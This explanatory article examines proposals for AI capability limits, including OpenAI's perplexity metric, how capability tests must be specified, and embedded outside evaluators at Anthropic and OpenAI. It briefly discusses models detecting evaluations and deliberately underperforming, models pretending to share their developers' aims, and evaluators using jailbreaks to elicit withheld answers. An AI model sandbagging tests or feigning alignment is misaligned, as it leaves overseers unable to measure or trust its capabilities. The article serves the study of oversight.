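OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki proposed it as a shared yardstick in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. In OpenAI's statement on human control on 30 November, Altman and Brockman called perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for common capability thresholds.

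For a text of n tokens, the definitions are

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came first, and so on. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in a scaling law.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, and their average, 1.21, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^1.21, or about 3.4, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among 3.4 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 has a log-perplexity of 0.87 and a perplexity of about 2.4.

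Pachocki writes that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 on OpenAI's sample of its own code began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not go past it until they can monitor AI behavior better. He set no limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal also doesn't name anyone to verify the milestone.

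Perplexity has two advantages as the metric for a pledge. It falls when algorithms or data improve, even if training compute stays the same. A developer can also measure it throughout pretraining, or forecast it from smaller runs, and so stop a run before the model crosses the limit.

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories because developers use different test texts and training data. They also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total negative log-probability of 200. Log-perplexity is the average per token, so it is 0.8 for a model that divides the passage into 250 tokens and 1.0 for one that divides it into 200. Averaged per byte, both score 0.2.

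Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, as explaining that the two companies use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suleyman expects that other comparisons may need a per-byte measure and different test texts.

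InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures because they come from its internal code. If OpenAI published the code, developers could train on it and spoil the test. An independent body could avoid both problems by testing models on its own secret texts. Those texts would need to cover many subjects. If they contained only code, a developer could meet the limit by training on less code while its model improved at biology.

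Pachocki's most serious caveat for a pledge is that perplexity does not capture gains from reasoning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores. If those scores can be validly compared, a limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's log-perplexity would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made up to late 2025.

Nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach, either. On OpenAI's sample, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 halves the avoidable error if that floor is 0.6, but removes only about 17% of it if the floor is 0.3. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so developers could badly misjudge how much capability a given limit allows.

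### What a test has to fix

A model's score can depend heavily on the software that connects it to the test. Suppose a model scores 65% on a set of puzzles with the plain software that evaluators use for every model, and 95% with software that its developer designed to help it keep track of long tasks. If the developer had pledged not to exceed 80%, it would comply in the first test and break the pledge in the second.

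The plain software is better for comparing models because it is the same for all of them. The higher result is the better guide to a cap on deployable capability, because the developer could use its own software in its products or research.

A pledge has to specify the tools and software that evaluators may use, because these can change the result. In the 2024 test, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed worse than human experts on biology questions, but it beat them in some cases when it had bioinformatics software.

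The inference budget needs to limit tokens, time and attempts per task, since longer reasoning and repeated attempts can raise the score. The pledge also has to specify the success rate at which task length is measured. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, could complete, with 50% success, tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes. At 80% success, the length fell to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By these estimates, the model would exceed a one-hour ceiling set at 50% success but not one set at 80%.

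Evaluators need the exact version of the model, which they can identify by a hash of its weights, and a rule for when later changes, such as new post-training, require a new test. They should also test a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because refusals hide an ability without removing it. In the 2024 test, evaluators used jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) to get answers that Claude was supposed to withhold.

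Finally, the pledge has to cover internal models. Otherwise a company could keep its released models below the limit and use a stronger one for research.

### Saturation and deliberate underperformance

A benchmark can't measure further progress once the best models score near 100%. Pachocki notes that by GPT-4, models had largely saturated the benmarks used in the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Saturation is less of a problem for a single fixed capability limit than for tracking progress, because the test only has to work near the limit. A pledge with successive limits, like the one OpenAI proposes, needs a new test each time models approach the top score on the old one.

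A company that has promised a ceiling on capability benefits from low test scores, whereas companies usually want high ones. It could give the model poor instructions, leave out useful tools or delay some post-training until after the test. A model might also detect that it is being tested and do worse than it could. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations as they improve.

Evaluators can compare a model's test results with its performance in everyday work at the company. They can also briefly train the model on tasks like those in the test, since a sudden large improvement would suggest it already had the ability. Neither check is conclusive. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants outside evaluators to be able to recognise when an evaluation fails, for instance because a model is pretending to share its developers'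 aims.

### Testing after training

Unlike a compute limit, most capability tests can't be applied until a model has been trained. By then the company can use the weights for research, and a thief could copy them. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, and that testing them just before deployment is therefore not enough.

A developer can reduce this problem by testing saved checkpoints during training. But a checkpoint that hasn't gone through post-training may perform far worse than the finished model, so a low score is only weak evidence that the finished model will lack the capability. Perplexity works better at this stage because it measures pretraining directly.

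### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. They could test unreleased models and check that the company hadn't chosen unusually weak test conditions. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving such evaluators access similar to its employees', and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has done this with one organisation, METR. By 15 October, six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including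 checkpoints, source code and training data.

| Evaluator | Work | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks in one report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert their developers | Four months; only pre-approved staff unless OpenAI agrees |
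| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that run only |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of tests for alignment | Six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals and training runs | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these tasks is to check that a model stays below an agreed level of capability. The closest example is METR's November report on Anthropic's pace, for which METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the heavy redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions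 made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic can't veto what its embedded METR team publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions. METR has contradicted the company before, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) found that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was weak evidence.

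OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

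The restriction on Transluce would be the most damaging to a capability pledge. If evaluators can't publish results about internal-only models, the public can't learn that such a model has passed the limit. Anthropic's restriction on architecture matters more for a compute pledge, because an evaluator needs the number of active parameters to calculate training compute from a model's design.

### Pairing a compute limit with a capability test

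A company could adopt both kinds of limit. Before a training run, it would declare its planned compute and expected perplexity. Evaluators would measure perplexity at checkpoints, and the company would stop the run if the model improved much faster than forecast. After post-training, and before anyone used the model for research, the evaluators would test its dangerous abilities under the strongest set-up available. They would repeat the tests after any major change in tools or post-training.

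Combining a compute limit with a capability limit covers gaps that either would leave on its own. The compute limit applies before a dangerous model exists, and audits can verify it without relying on the model's behavior. Capability tests can catch a small model that has become dangerous through distillation or better algorithms. A dangerous model is less likely to get past both limits than past either one, though a company determined to evade one would also try to evade the other.

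False alarms would become more common. If each limit wrongly blocked 10% of harmless models, the two together would block 19%. A company might accept this for models that could help with cyberattacks, but it would be harder to justify for a model that mostly writes business reports.

Good tests also take time. Apollo's work at OpenAI will last four months, while Anthropic's two main launches of the autumn were 48 days apart. If every new model needed a four-month assessment, a company launching at that pace would finish two more models before evaluators were done with the first. Evaluators are already short of capacity. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI and handed much of their analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).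 Tests of hacking ability can also cause harm, as the break-ins of 2026 showed.

Who pays for the tests affects how far outsiders can trust them. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. OpenAI and Anthropic also choose their own evaluators. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Amodei called on 30 November for a law requiring independent testing. Such a law could make evaluators less dependent on the companies if it let someone else choose them.

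The pledge also needs a rule for models that meet one limit but not the other. If a model is within the compute limit but fails the capability test, the company should not deploy it and should lower the compute limit for the next run, because its methods have evidently improved. If a model exceeds the compute limit but scores low, evaluators should first suspect the test, and the company shouldn't be able to use the low score to excuse the larger run.
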